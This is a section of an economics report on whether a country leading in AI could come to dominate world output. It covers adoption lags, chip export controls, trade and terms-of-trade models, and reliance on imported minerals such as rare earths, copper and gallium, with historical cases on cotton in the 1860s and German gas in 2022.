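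### From having a model to using it

A seven-month lead in using AI would add little to the leader's share of world output. If full automation raised its growth by 16 percentage points a year and everyone else followed seven months later, a leader with 25% of world output would end up with about 27%. Even if its output doubled every year, it would reach only about a third. To reach 90% in seven months, it would have to double its output about every six weeks.

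Firms in other countries don't need to wait for the best models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, and that most corporate AI work does not require the smartest model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Even so, Kokotajlo thinks a model six months behind would be very uncompetitive during an intelligence explosion, when six months would mean a much larger difference in ability.

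A country can have a model without its firms using it to produce more. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a survey in which 83% of Chinese firms and 65% of American ones regularly used generative AI. American firms were ahead in deeper use, such as automating a whole process, by 24% to 19%. These numbers depend heavily on the question asked. The same paper also cites an adoption rate of 15% for Chinese firms in 2023. The U.S. Census Bureau asks whether firms use AI to produce goods and services, and the White House reports that only about 10% did in September 2025.

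Low-income countries use far less generative AI than richer ones. The White House reports that middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1%. It also reports that only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States and that Israel and Singapore used Anthropic's Claude most per person. These figures count conversations and visits, so they don't measure how much production AI has taken over.

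Factories may matter more than chatbot traffic if the leader's growth depends on machines that build machines. China installs about 52% of the world's new industrial robots each year, according to Qian and Liu. China could therefore be several months behind in AI and still automate physical production first.

### What a ten-year lag would do

In Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Latham-Proença calculated how much a long lag in using AI would reduce incomes in poorer countries. ChatGDP's estimate that the lag would leave their average incomes at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been comes from this calculation. He assumes that rich economies take 15 years to go from today's level of automation to full automation, with a few years for software and research, then roughly another decade for power plants, factories and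 changes in regulation. He assumes poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

The table applies his formulas. Growth starts at 2% a year in the rich economies and 2.5% in the poorer ones, and automation eventually adds 16 percentage points to both.

| Year | Growth in rich economies | Growth in poorer economies | Poorer economies' income, as a share of what it would be with no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
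| 0 | 2% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.5% | 96% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 2.5% | 71% |
| 15 | 18% | 4.9% | 38% |
| 20 | 18% | 12.7% | 23% |
| 25 | 18% | 18.5% | 20% |

Most of the loss comes between years 10 and 20, when the rich economies are growing fastest and the poorer ones have barely begun to automate. Even if machines took over only half of the tasks that people now do, a ten-year lag would still leave poorer countries' incomes after 25 years at about 57% of what they would have been with no lag.

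Two of his four reasons for the lag are that poorer countries have costly loans and low wages. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000. The other two reasons are that poorer countries depend more on physical work such as farming and mining, which AI will probably automate later than office work, and that they lack other things automation needs. A Chinese car factory that already has robots can easily add one more, while Zambia would first have to build the factory.

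Germany, Japan and South Korea have high wages, cheap loans and many factories, so these reasons for automating late hardly apply to them. Latham-Proença himself counts China as a leading economy. A ten-year lag would take a leader to about 60% of world output only if Japan and Germany automated as late as Malawi.

Latham-Proença concedes that his conclusion would matter much less if AI automated only office work, because poorer countries could then specialise in physical work. AI might also shorten the lag by supplying skills that poorer countries lack, for example by helping a Nigerian firm run a chemical plant despite a shortage of chemical engineers. He thinks this helps, but not enough to overcome the four obstacles. Strict rules might slow automation in rich countries, but he argues that competition among the United States, China and Europe has pushed them to weaken regulation. Even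 if rich democracies did regulate heavily, he would expect the Gulf states to automate before the poorest countries did.

What happens after year 25 matters as much as the lag. The gap never closes if growth stays high everywhere, but if the boost fades, followers keep growing fast for some years after the leaders slow down, and catch up. Followers might also grow faster than the leaders, but only if they can copy what drives the growth. He doubts they could, because he expects most of the gains during the transition to come from machines that are expensive to copy.

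### What a government could hold back

A government that wanted to slow copying could restrict chips more easily than models, because a chip can't be copied like a file. The United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips and key equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. The White House estimates that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the underlying data cover only 10% to 20% of the world total. Qian and Liu cite a Chinese estimate that gives China 39% and the United States 31%, so the two estimates probably include different equipment.

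Chinese developers have kept access to American hardware despite the controls, and the White House reports that they have trained almost all their models on it. The controls have not pushed Chinese models years behind. The average lag is seven months, but that figure covers only the years after the first controls began, so it doesn't show how large the lag would have been without them. Less computing power still makes research harder, because developers can run fewer experiments.

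Chip controls might slow the use of AI more than its development. If AI systems did the work, a country's chips would limit how many AI workers it could run. Suppose a follower had the leader's best model and the same number of other machines per head, but a fifth as many chips. Under the formula from the start of the report, with a third of income going to capital, it would produce about a third as much per head as the leader. The shortage would hold back its output until it could make or buy enough chips. Davidson expects China to learn from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's innovations as it builds its own chip industry.

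A government could also stop its companies from selling AI services abroad, which would make distillation harder and keep foreign firms from using the best systems to copy products. But the companies would lose a large part of their revenue, and foreign customers could turn to other suppliers. The Chinese models on OpenRouter are already a cheaper alternative for much corporate work. AISI points out that nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released, so a ban would fail if any country close behind the leader published its models.

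The United States has tried to sell AI abroad as well as restrict it. The White House describes exports as a route to American dominance in AI, and the European Union has agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Davidson thinks the most likely way to stop technology from spreading is for the United States and its allies to extend the existing chip controls against authoritarian countries. The United States would still share its technology with other rich economies, so the whole bloc might outgrow the rest of the world, rather than the United States alone.

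## Trade: how gains pass to other countries

A leader that kept every technique secret would still pass some of its gains to other countries, because its growth would make its exports cheaper. If its robots made a hundred times as many goods, it could sell the extra ones abroad only at lower prices, so foreign buyers would get more for their money. Its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, would worsen, and it would have to export more to pay for the same imports.

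How far prices fall depends on how readily buyers switch to the leader's goods. The elasticity of demand, σ, measures this. If σ is 3, a 1% fall in the relative price of the leader's goods raises relative purchases of them by about 3%. With a constant σ, the value of the leader's output changes as follows:

change in relative value = (change in relative quantity)^((σ − 1) / σ)

Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output, and the quantity it produces rises 100-fold relative to everyone else's. The table assumes that people everywhere buy the same mix of goods, that all goods can cross borders, and that the rest of the world produces no more than before.

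| Elasticity (σ) | Relative price of the leader's goods | Relative value of its output | Leader's share of world output | Rest of the world's real income | Rise in relative quantity needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical goods | unchanged | up 100-fold | 97% | unchanged | 27-fold |
| 5 | falls 60% | up 40-fold | 93% | up 1.8-fold | 62-fold |
| 3 | falls 78% | up 21.5-fold | 88% | up 2.5-fold | 140-fold |
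| 1.5 | falls 95% | up 4.6-fold | 61% | up 3.6-fold | about 20,000-fold |
| 1 | falls 99% | unchanged | 25% | up 3.2-fold | never gets there |

With an elasticity of 3, a leader that produces 100 times as much as before can buy only about 53 times as much with its income. The other countries become two and a half times as rich without producing more. With an elasticity of 1, people spend a fixed fraction of their income on the leader's goods, so producing more doesn't raise its share of world output. An elasticity below about 1.3 would keep the leader under half of world output.

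No single elasticity fits all goods. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study for the OECD, uses elasticities that other economists estimated from tariff changes. These are high for goods that are much the same everywhere, such as oil, and lower for cars. Goods from different industries are much harder to swap, since a carmaker cannot easily use plastic instead of steel. The leader's share would therefore depend on what it made. If it made the same range of goods as everyone else, it could take their customers in each market. If it specialised in AI services and robots while others sold food, ore and personal care, its goods would become cheap relative to theirs.

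### How trade can hold shares steady

Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, show that trade alone can keep countries growing at the same rate. Every country in their model is an AK economy, in which doubling the machines always doubles output, and no country learns from another. Without trade, countries that save more or have better technology grow faster forever. With trade, each country makes its own set of products, and a country that builds machines faster than average has to accept lower prices for its exports. Each new machine then earns less, so people there build fewer. The country's growth also raises demand for other countries' products, which makes machines more profitable abroad. In the long run every country grows at the same rate, even with only a small amount of trade.

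A steady share can still be a very large one. From their equations, the effect of a cost advantage in building machines on the leader's relative income works out as:

rise in relative income = (cost advantage)^((σ − 1) / τ)

Here τ is the share of income spent on traded goods. Suppose the leader can build machines at half the cost, σ is 2.5 and τ is 30%. Its income relative to everyone else's then rises 32-fold before levelling off. A leader that starts with 25% of world output would end up with about 91%. If τ were 60%, its share would level off at about 65%. The less countries trade, the more the leader's share grows before falling prices stop it.

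Acemoglu and Ventura also estimate the effect from data on many countries. Holding technology and other influences on long-run income constant, they find that each extra percentage point of growth goes with a 0.6-point worsening in the terms of trade. In their model, this implies an elasticity of roughly 2 to 2.7, depending on how growth is measured. At those values, the hundredfold rise in the table would raise the leader's share of world output to between 77% and 86%. But their evidence comes from ordinary differences in growth, so it is a weak guide to a change that large.

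Full automation could weaken the effect in two ways. First, the leader might grow by inventing new products instead of making more of the old ones. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, a country that made 100 times as much, spread over 100 times as many products, would not have to cut its prices. Second, the leader might become able to make everything itself. In the model, investment becomes less profitable because building machines requires some imported parts, which cost more and more of the country's own goods. A country whose robots could build robots from domestic parts would avoid this and keep growing at its own rate.

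### Growth that makes a country poorer

Growth can in principle make a country poorer if it lowers the price of the country's exports enough. Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, worked out when this happens in a model with two countries and two goods where only one country grows. He found the price of imports, relative to exports, at which growth would leave that country exactly as well off as before. If the country would want to import more at that price than foreigners would supply, the price of imports would have to rise further, and the country would end up poorer than if it had not grown.

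Bhagwati found that this requires at least one of two unusual conditions. Foreigners must respond to cheaper goods by giving up fewer of their own in exchange, or growth must reduce the country's own production of the goods it imports. He thought the second was less far-fetched than it sounds, because extra labour can draw land and other resources away from industries that need a lot of land. A country that added millions of AI workers might similarly grow less of its own food, at least until it could automate farming too.

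In the simple model behind the first table, growth would make a leader with a quarter of world output poorer only if the elasticity were below 0.75. Acemoglu and Ventura assume an elasticity above 1, which rules this out.

A government could also prevent the loss. In *Optimal Policies and Immiserizing Growth* (1969), Bhagwati pointed out that growth no longer makes a country poorer if the country sets the best possible tariff. A tax on exports works much the same way, because it stops the country's firms from driving down their own prices. If foreign demand had an elasticity of 3, a single seller would earn the most by charging 50% above cost. The leader would then keep more of the gain, though it would sell less abroad.

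### Why the leader needs half of world output

Trade also matters when growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, because countries that trade freely speed up together. On Davidson's growth curve in the Forethought essay, if a leader with 25% of world output stopped trading with all other countries, their combined output would approach infinity before the leader's had risen by more than half. A leader with over 50% of world output could stop trading and still outgrow the rest.

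Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. China might pass half instead if building the most advanced AI required a huge expansion of industry.

A country with a short lead would have to grow very fast to reach half of world output. American AI models are now about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average. To go from a quarter of world output to half in that time, the leader would have to triple its output, doubling it every four and a half months, while the rest of the world did not grow. If its prices also fell as its output grew, with an elasticity of 3, it would have to make 5.2 times as much, which means doubling about every three months.

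A leading country could reach half of world output sooner with allies than alone, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half. A leader that produces less than half by itself would need to keep enough allies in the bloc to make up the difference.

However, a bare majority would bring little advantage for a long time. The table applies Davidson's growth curve to two blocs that stop trading and do not copy each other.

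| Leading bloc's share at the split | Growth it needs to reach 90% | Growth of the other bloc in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold | 23-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold | 1.6-fold |

A bloc with 51% would have to multiply its output almost 200 times without hitting a shortage of energy or materials. Its rivals would also have time to copy it or to win over one of its members.

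### Could the leader afford to stop trading?

No country makes everything it needs, so leaving world trade would reduce a country's output at first. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that produced more than half of world output before the break would still do so afterwards, and would be on course to outgrow the others. This would give it a strong bargaining position, and the others might accept a deal that spared everyone the loss but still let the leader pull ahead.

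The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output kept rising, but more slowly than with full trade. Davidson finds this especially plausible. If its output came to double every year, or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss.

The simple trade model gives some support to this, because a country that already makes most of the goods it buys loses less when trade stops. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and the elasticity is 1.5. Ending trade would cut the leader's real income to 36% of its former level and the others' to 16%. With an elasticity of 3, the figures would be 77% and 63%. Ending trade would also stop falling export prices from holding back the leader's growth.

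These figures assume that every foreign product has at least some substitute, but the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing advanced chips have none. In Davidson's example, the United States would have to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it could make more chips. Its existing chips would keep working, so its output might not fall much at first. But if AI systems did most of the work, the country could not add many of them until it had replaced ASML's machines.

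The other countries would still be growing in the meantime. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and the break cuts everyone's output to a third, leaving the leader with 20% of the original total and the others with 13.3%. If the others kept ASML and doubled their output every year while the leader stood still, they would catch up in seven months. They would have shortages too, and might lose the leader's best AI and chip designs. The outcome would depend on which side replaced its missing inputs first, which is hard to predict from shares of world output.

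A country that expected the leader to outgrow it with or without a deal would have little reason to refuse one. But if the Netherlands could stall the leader's growth by refusing to sell it chipmaking equipment, it could demand a share of the leader's technology in return, or a promise to keep markets open. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for a bloc that includes the Netherlands and the other countries in the chip industry. A leader on its own would do better to buy equipment and build up its own suppliers before breaking off trade, though its trading partners might notice.

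Minerals and energy raise a similar problem, since no amount of research can put an ore deposit inside the leader's borders.

### Who gains when foreign factories use the leader's AI

While trade lasts, American AI would direct production in many foreign factories, and who earned the gains would depend largely on competition among AI companies. Suppose a German factory earns 100 a year without AI and could earn 300 with American AI, before paying for it. Running the AI costs the seller 10. If several companies offered equally good systems, competition would push the price down towards 10, and the factory would keep about 290. A company with no rivals could charge almost 200, leaving the factory only slightly better off.

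A monopolist would have less power if the factory could use a free model that was a few months behind. Suppose that model would let the factory earn 250, also at a running cost of 10. The Germans could then keep 240 without buying anything from America, so the American company could charge at most 60. Its profit would come only from its lead over the free model.

The government of the leading country could get a similar result by taxing AI exports. Competing companies would still sell at cost, but a tax of up to 50 per factory would raise the German buyer's price to as much as 60. The money would go to the government instead of the companies.

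Over time, the division of these gains could also change who owns the factories. Davidson asks whether American companies could use their share to buy most of the world's physical capital. A monopolist earning 190 a year from every factory would have the money to try, so the leader's income could grow much faster than production on its own soil. If competition left the gains with the Germans, they could afford to keep their factories and build more.

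### What trade models of AI predict

Two international organisations have published estimates of how trade will spread the gains from AI, though neither examines full automation. For the OECD, Filippucci and colleagues estimate AI's effect on income per person over the next ten years. They start with experiments in which AI made workers about 30% more productive at certain tasks. For each industry and country, they multiply this gain by the share of tasks that AI can help with and by the expected rise in the share of firms using it. They then put the results into a model of trade among 76 countries with 45 industries each.

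| Scenario | How fast firms take up AI | Extra growth in income per person, OECD countries (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | as with electricity | 0.03 to 0.4 |
| Medium | as with computers and the internet | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Fast | as with mobile phones | 0.2 to 1.2 |

The slow scenario also limits AI to what language models could do in 2023, while the other two allow for broader abilities. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top of each range, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. China and India gain between 0.4 and 1 point if they adopt AI quickly.

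These gains would barely change countries' shares of world output. If a country with a quarter of world output grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster for ten years, and no other country gained anything, its share would rise to just over 27%.

The model includes the price effect described above. Countries that adopt AI widely can still gain when their export prices fall relative to their import prices, because they produce so much more. Buyers elsewhere benefit from the cheaper goods. In Latin American and Central and Eastern European members of the OECD, imports made cheaper by foreign AI account for up to about half of the total gain.

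However, cheaper imports are a poor substitute for adopting AI. Filippucci and colleagues also calculated what would happen to each country if it were the only one not to adopt AI. The typical OECD country would gain only about 0.03 points a year, because its firms would lose customers at home and abroad, cancelling out most of the benefit of cheaper imports. Britain, which exports a lot of financial services, and Israel, which exports a lot of computer services, would each lose about 0.2 points a year through weaker sales.

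A country might also learn to use AI from its suppliers. Filippucci and colleagues found that this effect made little difference when they based its strength on evidence from patents. When they made it about six times as strong, Mexico's gain tripled because Mexico trades so much with the United States, but the ranking of countries stayed largely the same.

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) *World Trade Report 2025* projects that by 2040 AI will make world trade 34% to 37% larger than it would otherwise be, and world GDP 12% to 13% larger. Unlike the OECD study, the report models AI services as something countries sell to each other, with a few regions producing most of them.

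The WTO's scenarios differ mainly in how far poorer countries catch up. If they don't, incomes rise by 14% in high-income economies, 11% in middle-income ones and 8% in low-income ones. If poorer countries improve their digital infrastructure, incomes rise by 12% in high- and middle-income economies and 11% in low-income ones. If they also adopt AI more widely and partly catch up in how well they use it, incomes rise by 15% in low-income economies and 14% in middle-income ones.

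Part of this convergence comes from a change in the kind of AI the scenarios assume. The first scenario in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, by Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, assumes advanced AI that mainly helps highly skilled workers, while the other two give a larger role to basic AI that helps less skilled ones. Less skilled workers are more common in poorer countries, so these countries would gain from that change even if their infrastructure stayed the same.

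The estimates also depend on competition and open trade. Filippucci and colleagues leave out the production of AI and assume that competition among its sellers will pass the gains on to users, so their model does not cover a monopolist that charges German factories almost as much as its AI is worth to them. They add that new trade barriers would weaken the effects they describe. Most countries rely on imported inputs for AI. The WTO puts world trade in chips, raw materials and other goods used for AI at $2.3 trillion in 2023.

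Both models also describe far smaller changes than a country would need to outgrow the rest of the world. Filippucci and colleagues mention AGI only as a possibility that could bring faster and accelerating growth, and they do not model how countries decide to save and build more machines. In *Through the looking glass*, the paper behind the WTO's simulations, Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) find that AI adds 13.2% to world GDP over 15 years in the most favourable case. An economy growing at the 18% a year that Korinek and Suh calculate for full automation would grow that much in about nine months.

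## Minerals and energy that the leader must import

An economy of robots could build more robots, mines and smelters, but it could not make more copper ore, oil or land. These inputs matter little while machines are scarce, because they make up a small part of the cost of most goods. As machines multiply, each one has less ore and energy to work with, and these inputs can become the bottleneck that workers used to be.

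The formula for growth in a fully automated economy, s × A − δ, leaves out the supply of minerals and energy because it assumes that doubling the machines always doubles output. Latham-Proença warns that even if machines could do every task, growth could be much lower than his 18% benchmark if land, energy or materials ran short.

### When machines outgrow materials

Suppose ore and energy make up 5% of production costs, and machines, including AI workers, make up the other 95%. If the number of machines rises 100-fold while the supply of ore and energy stays the same, the effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily machines can replace ore and energy. Extra machines might reduce the need for them by building lighter products, for example, or by sorting more metal out of waste.

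If the elasticity is one, which is the Cobb-Douglas case, output rises by a factor of 100^0.95, or about 79. If it is 0.5, the formula is:

rise in output = 1 / (0.95 / m + 0.05)

Here m is the factor by which the number of machines grows. When m is 100, output rises about 17-fold. Adding more machines shrinks the first term towards zero, so output stays below 20 times its starting level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output when machines rise 100-fold | Share of output that goes to the owners of materials |
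|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79-fold | 5% |
| 0.5 | 17-fold | 84% |
| 0.1 | 1.4-fold | nearly all |

In a competitive market, the owners of materials earn, for each unit, what one more unit would add to output, and that amount grows as materials become scarcer relative to machines. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the owners of materials receive half of output once machines have multiplied 19-fold. Once machines have multiplied 100-fold, the owners of materials earn about 280 times as much as at the start, and the owners of machines only 2.8 times as much.

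The leader's share of world output therefore depends heavily on who owns the materials. GDP excludes the value of imported materials, so if a country makes 17 times as much but pays most of the proceeds to foreign mines, its GDP grows less than 17-fold. In the next table, the leader starts with 25% of world output and increases its number of machines 100-fold. This assumes that the rest of the world's output changes only through its earnings from selling materials, and that other prices stay the same.

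| Part of its materials that the leader owns | Leader's final share of world output, elasticity 1 | Leader's final share, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 14% |
| Half | 94% | 49% |
| All | 96% | 85% |

With an elasticity of 0.5 and no materials of its own, the leader would end up with a smaller share than it started with. If the total supply cannot grow, buyers bid up the price even when many sellers compete, so the sellers would not need to form a cartel. The leader could reduce its loss of share by buying foreign mines before prices rose, though the governments there could tax the profits.

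The 5% is a round number. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) values the nonfuel output of American mines at $112 billion in 2025, less than 0.4% of GDP. Energy costs several times as much. If all materials together made up only 1% of costs and the elasticity were 0.5, a 100-fold rise in machines could raise output 50-fold, but the owners of materials would still take half of that output.

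Nobody has measured the elasticity over a change this large. It is probably very low over weeks, since a glassworks that loses its gas can do little but shut down, and higher over decades, when engineers can redesign products and plants. Aluminium already replaces copper in power cables and car radiators, and many Chinese batteries contain iron and phosphate instead of cobalt.

### New mines, recycling and sunlight

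Robots could also mine more materials. If the supply of materials rose tenfold while machines rose 100-fold, output would rise 69-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two, and the owners of materials would receive about a third of that output.

Miners have sometimes expanded supply quickly. Lithium production outside the United States rose 48-fold, from 6,100 tons in 1994 to about 290,000 tons in 2025, according to the U.S. Geological Survey, which works out to 13% a year. World output of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, rose sixfold over the same period, or 6% a year. Even lithium production, which started from a very low level, grew more slowly than an economy growing at 18% a year. Automated exploration and construction might speed up mining, but an economy that doubled every year would need mining to grow far faster than it did for either metal.

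Copper production starts from a much larger base, about 23 million tons in 2025, no more than the year before. The U.S. Geological Survey counts about 1.5 billion tons of copper in known deposits and estimates that another 3.5 billion remain undiscovered. At 100 times today's rate of mining, the known deposits would last less than eight months and the undiscovered ones about another year and a half. An economy that grew 100-fold would have to use far less copper for each dollar of output.

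Recycling helps a slow-growing economy much more than a fast-growing one. Suppose that machines last 20 years and recyclers recover all the copper in them. If copper use grows by 3% a year, old machines can supply 55% of each year's needs, because the economy used more than half as much copper when it built them. If copper use grows by 30% a year, they can supply only about 0.5%. The United States gets about 30% of its copper from scrap today, but more than four fifths of that scrap is factory waste rather than worn-out products.

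Energy is a less rigid limit. Sunlight delivers several thousand times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use, and factories can make more solar panels. Energy could therefore be close to a reproducible input for a large country that had the land, the metals and a few years to build. In the short run, the country would depend on the power plants and fuel it already had.

### Where the materials come from

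AI and robots need copper for wiring, rare earths for motor magnets, gallium for some chips, and lithium and nickel for batteries. The table gives shares of world output in 2025, mostly from the U.S. Geological Survey. The refining figure for rare earths is the International Energy Agency's estimate for the magnet metals in 2024, reported in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

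| Material | Who mines it | Who refines it | Net imports as a share of US use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile 23%, Congo 14%, Peru 12%, China 8%, United States 4% | China 48%, United States 3% | 57% |
| Rare earths | China 69%, United States 13%, Australia 7% | China 91% | 67% |
| Gallium | a by-product of aluminium and zinc | China 99% | 100% |
| Lithium | Australia 32%, China 21%, Chile 19% (leaving out US output) | mostly China | over 50% |
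| Nickel | Indonesia, more than half | mostly Indonesia and China | 41% |

The United States imports more than half of its supply of 54 minerals and all of its supply of 16. Many of these come from friendly countries, such as Canada and Chile. Its weak point is the group of metals that China refines. According to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026), the United States imports all its heavy rare earth compounds and metals, including the terbium and dysprosium used in strong magnets, and all its terbium comes from China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that China's hold on raw materials, magnets and batteries threatens the supply chains for industrial robots, humanoid robots and self-driving cars. An automating leader would have to build these machines in the largest numbers.

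For several minerals, though, the United States lacks processing plants more than ore. In 2025 it exported about 340,000 tons of copper in ore and imported 1.7 million tons of refined copper, because it has only two smelters that process ore. Thirty years ago it was the dominant producer of lithium and a close second to China in rare earths. Its known deposits still hold about 30 million tons of lithium, roughly 100 times the world's yearly output. Gallium is also plentiful. The world uses under a thousand tons a year, and its bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tons. China dominates gallium production because it built the equipment to extract it. A leader with abundant robots and engineering could build its own equipment. This would probably take years at today's pace, but less if full automation sped up construction.

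Rare earths are a harder case. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* puts China's reserves (the ore that companies can mine at a profit) at 44 million tons and America's at 1.9 million. America's reserves would last 37 years at the current rate of mining, but about four if output had to rise tenfold. Brazil has 21 million tons, so if America were the leader, it would want Brazil in its bloc.

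If China led, it would depend on different imports. It refines nearly half the world's copper but mines only 8%, so it relies on ore from Chile, Peru and other countries. Its reserves of 41 million tons would last about three years at its current refining rate. It also buys more than 70% of its oil abroad, whereas the United States produces more oil and gas than it uses. China is stronger in electricity. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours, more than twice as much as the United States, and added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity, several times the US total. Much of the new capacity was wind and solar, which run for fewer hours than other plants, but China could probably power a large expansion of data centres and factories sooner than the United States could.

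### China's export controls

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, a metal used in fibre optics and infrared lenses, in August 2023, and banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024. The U.S. Geological Survey estimates that American imports of germanium metal fell from 21,000 to 7,000 kilograms in 2025, and that its price rose from $1,991 to $4,100 a kilogram. Imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55%, mostly through other suppliers, so the ban raised costs sharply without cutting off supply.

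In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China required licences for exports of seven rare earths to any country. In October it added five more and issued a rule under which companies outside China would have needed its permission to export any product containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material. Trump threatened a 100% duty on Chinese goods and a ban on sales of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

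The two governments settled within weeks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the October rules for a year and its ban on gallium and germanium until November 2026. The United States reportedly delayed a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). It also cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to a news agency report carried in Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). China's rare-earth exports rose by 75% between September and October, after three months of decline.

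China left the April licences in force and continued to forbid sales of gallium and germanium for military use. Trump said that the newest Nvidia chips would still not go to China. The deal shows that a country that controls a scarce input can make a rival postpone a technology restriction. But China didn't get the United States to drop its chip controls, which matter more for a country that wants to keep its lead in AI.

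The effect on American supplies of heavy rare earths was smaller than the headlines suggested. Johnston estimates that imports of their compounds and metals rose from 74 tons in 2024 to about 100 in 2025. The average price of terbium oxide rose by 24%, while that of dysprosium oxide fell by 7%. These annual figures could hide weeks when particular factories had no magnets, and they leave out the metals inside imported goods.

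The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the day before, China extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States renewed 178 exemptions from its own tariffs. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just urged China to carry out the original deal in full, and the US Trade Representative named rare earths among the things China still had to deliver. Later that month China also extended the pause on its gallium and germanium ban, to 27 January. The next day Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Because the pauses are so short, China can threaten every few weeks to restore the controls.

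Buyers have used the time to look for other suppliers, but new supply comes slowly. The American government lent $150 million to the operator of the country's main rare-earth mine, in California, for a plant to separate heavy rare earths, and a development agency approved a $465 million loan to a mine in Brazil. The government is also building Project Vault, a stockpile focused on rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals (U.S. Geological Survey, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware in late 2025, none of the Western projects for gallium, germanium and antimony was expected to reach full scale within a year.

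### Cotton in the 1860s and gas in 2022

Britain faced a much larger loss when it led the world in industry. Before the American Civil War, its mills got about four fifths of their cotton from the American South. In 1861 Southern planters and merchants held back their crop, hoping to force Britain to recognise the Confederacy, and the Northern navy then blockaded Southern ports. British cotton imports fell by more than half between 1860 and 1862, and the price more than quadrupled by 1864. At the end of 1862, nearly half a million people in the cotton districts of Lancashire and neighbouring counties were living on relief.

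Britain never recognised the Confederacy. Its mills had large stocks of cotton from good harvests before the war, so the shortage took several months to become severe. India more than doubled its cotton shipments to Britain by 1864, and Egypt nearly tripled its own. Indian cotton was shorter and dirtier, so British inventors patented machines to clean and spin it. The shortage caused great hardship in one region of Britain, but the South lost the income from its main export and lost the war.

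Germany's experience in 2022 was quicker and milder. Russia, which had supplied about 55% of Germany's imported gas, cut deliveries through the main pipeline in June and stopped them at the end of August, when the European wholesale price was more than ten times its level of early 2021. Some German industrialists had predicted mass unemployment if the gas stopped. Economists including Rüdiger Bachmann had estimated in March that a sudden end to Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by between 0.5% and 3%.

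The formula from the worked example gives similar results. If gas is 1% of a country's costs and 30% of it disappears, output falls by 0.4% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 2.3% with an elasticity of 0.1. Germany used about 14% less gas in 2022 than in previous years, bought more from Norway and the Netherlands, and opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December. Helped by a warm winter, its economy still grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023, although chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive industries cut output by nearly a fifth. Russia lost most of its European gas market, and in 2023 its state gas company, Gazprom, made its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

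Neither case involved a fast-growing economy. Germany had to run its existing factories on less gas, whereas a leader whose machines doubled every year would need twice as much of every input each year to keep growing at that rate.

### How long a supplier's hold lasts

Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, models one country threatening another with a trade crisis to win a concession. How much it can win depends on the shortages voters on each side would notice, whether third countries would keep supplying, how much the two countries depend on each other's trade, and how strongly people object to giving in to threats. The model fits the historical cases fairly well, since Britain and Germany both found other suppliers and had political reasons not to yield.

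Stockpiles can delay a shortage, but they run out sooner when an economy is growing quickly. A stock that covers one year's use at today's rate would last about nine months if use doubled every year, and a ten-year stock would last only three years. Governments that want to avoid running out are setting targets for domestic supply. Kranz notes that the US Department of Defense wants an American rare-earth industry that can meet all of the department's needs, and China has aimed to make 70% of the chips it uses.

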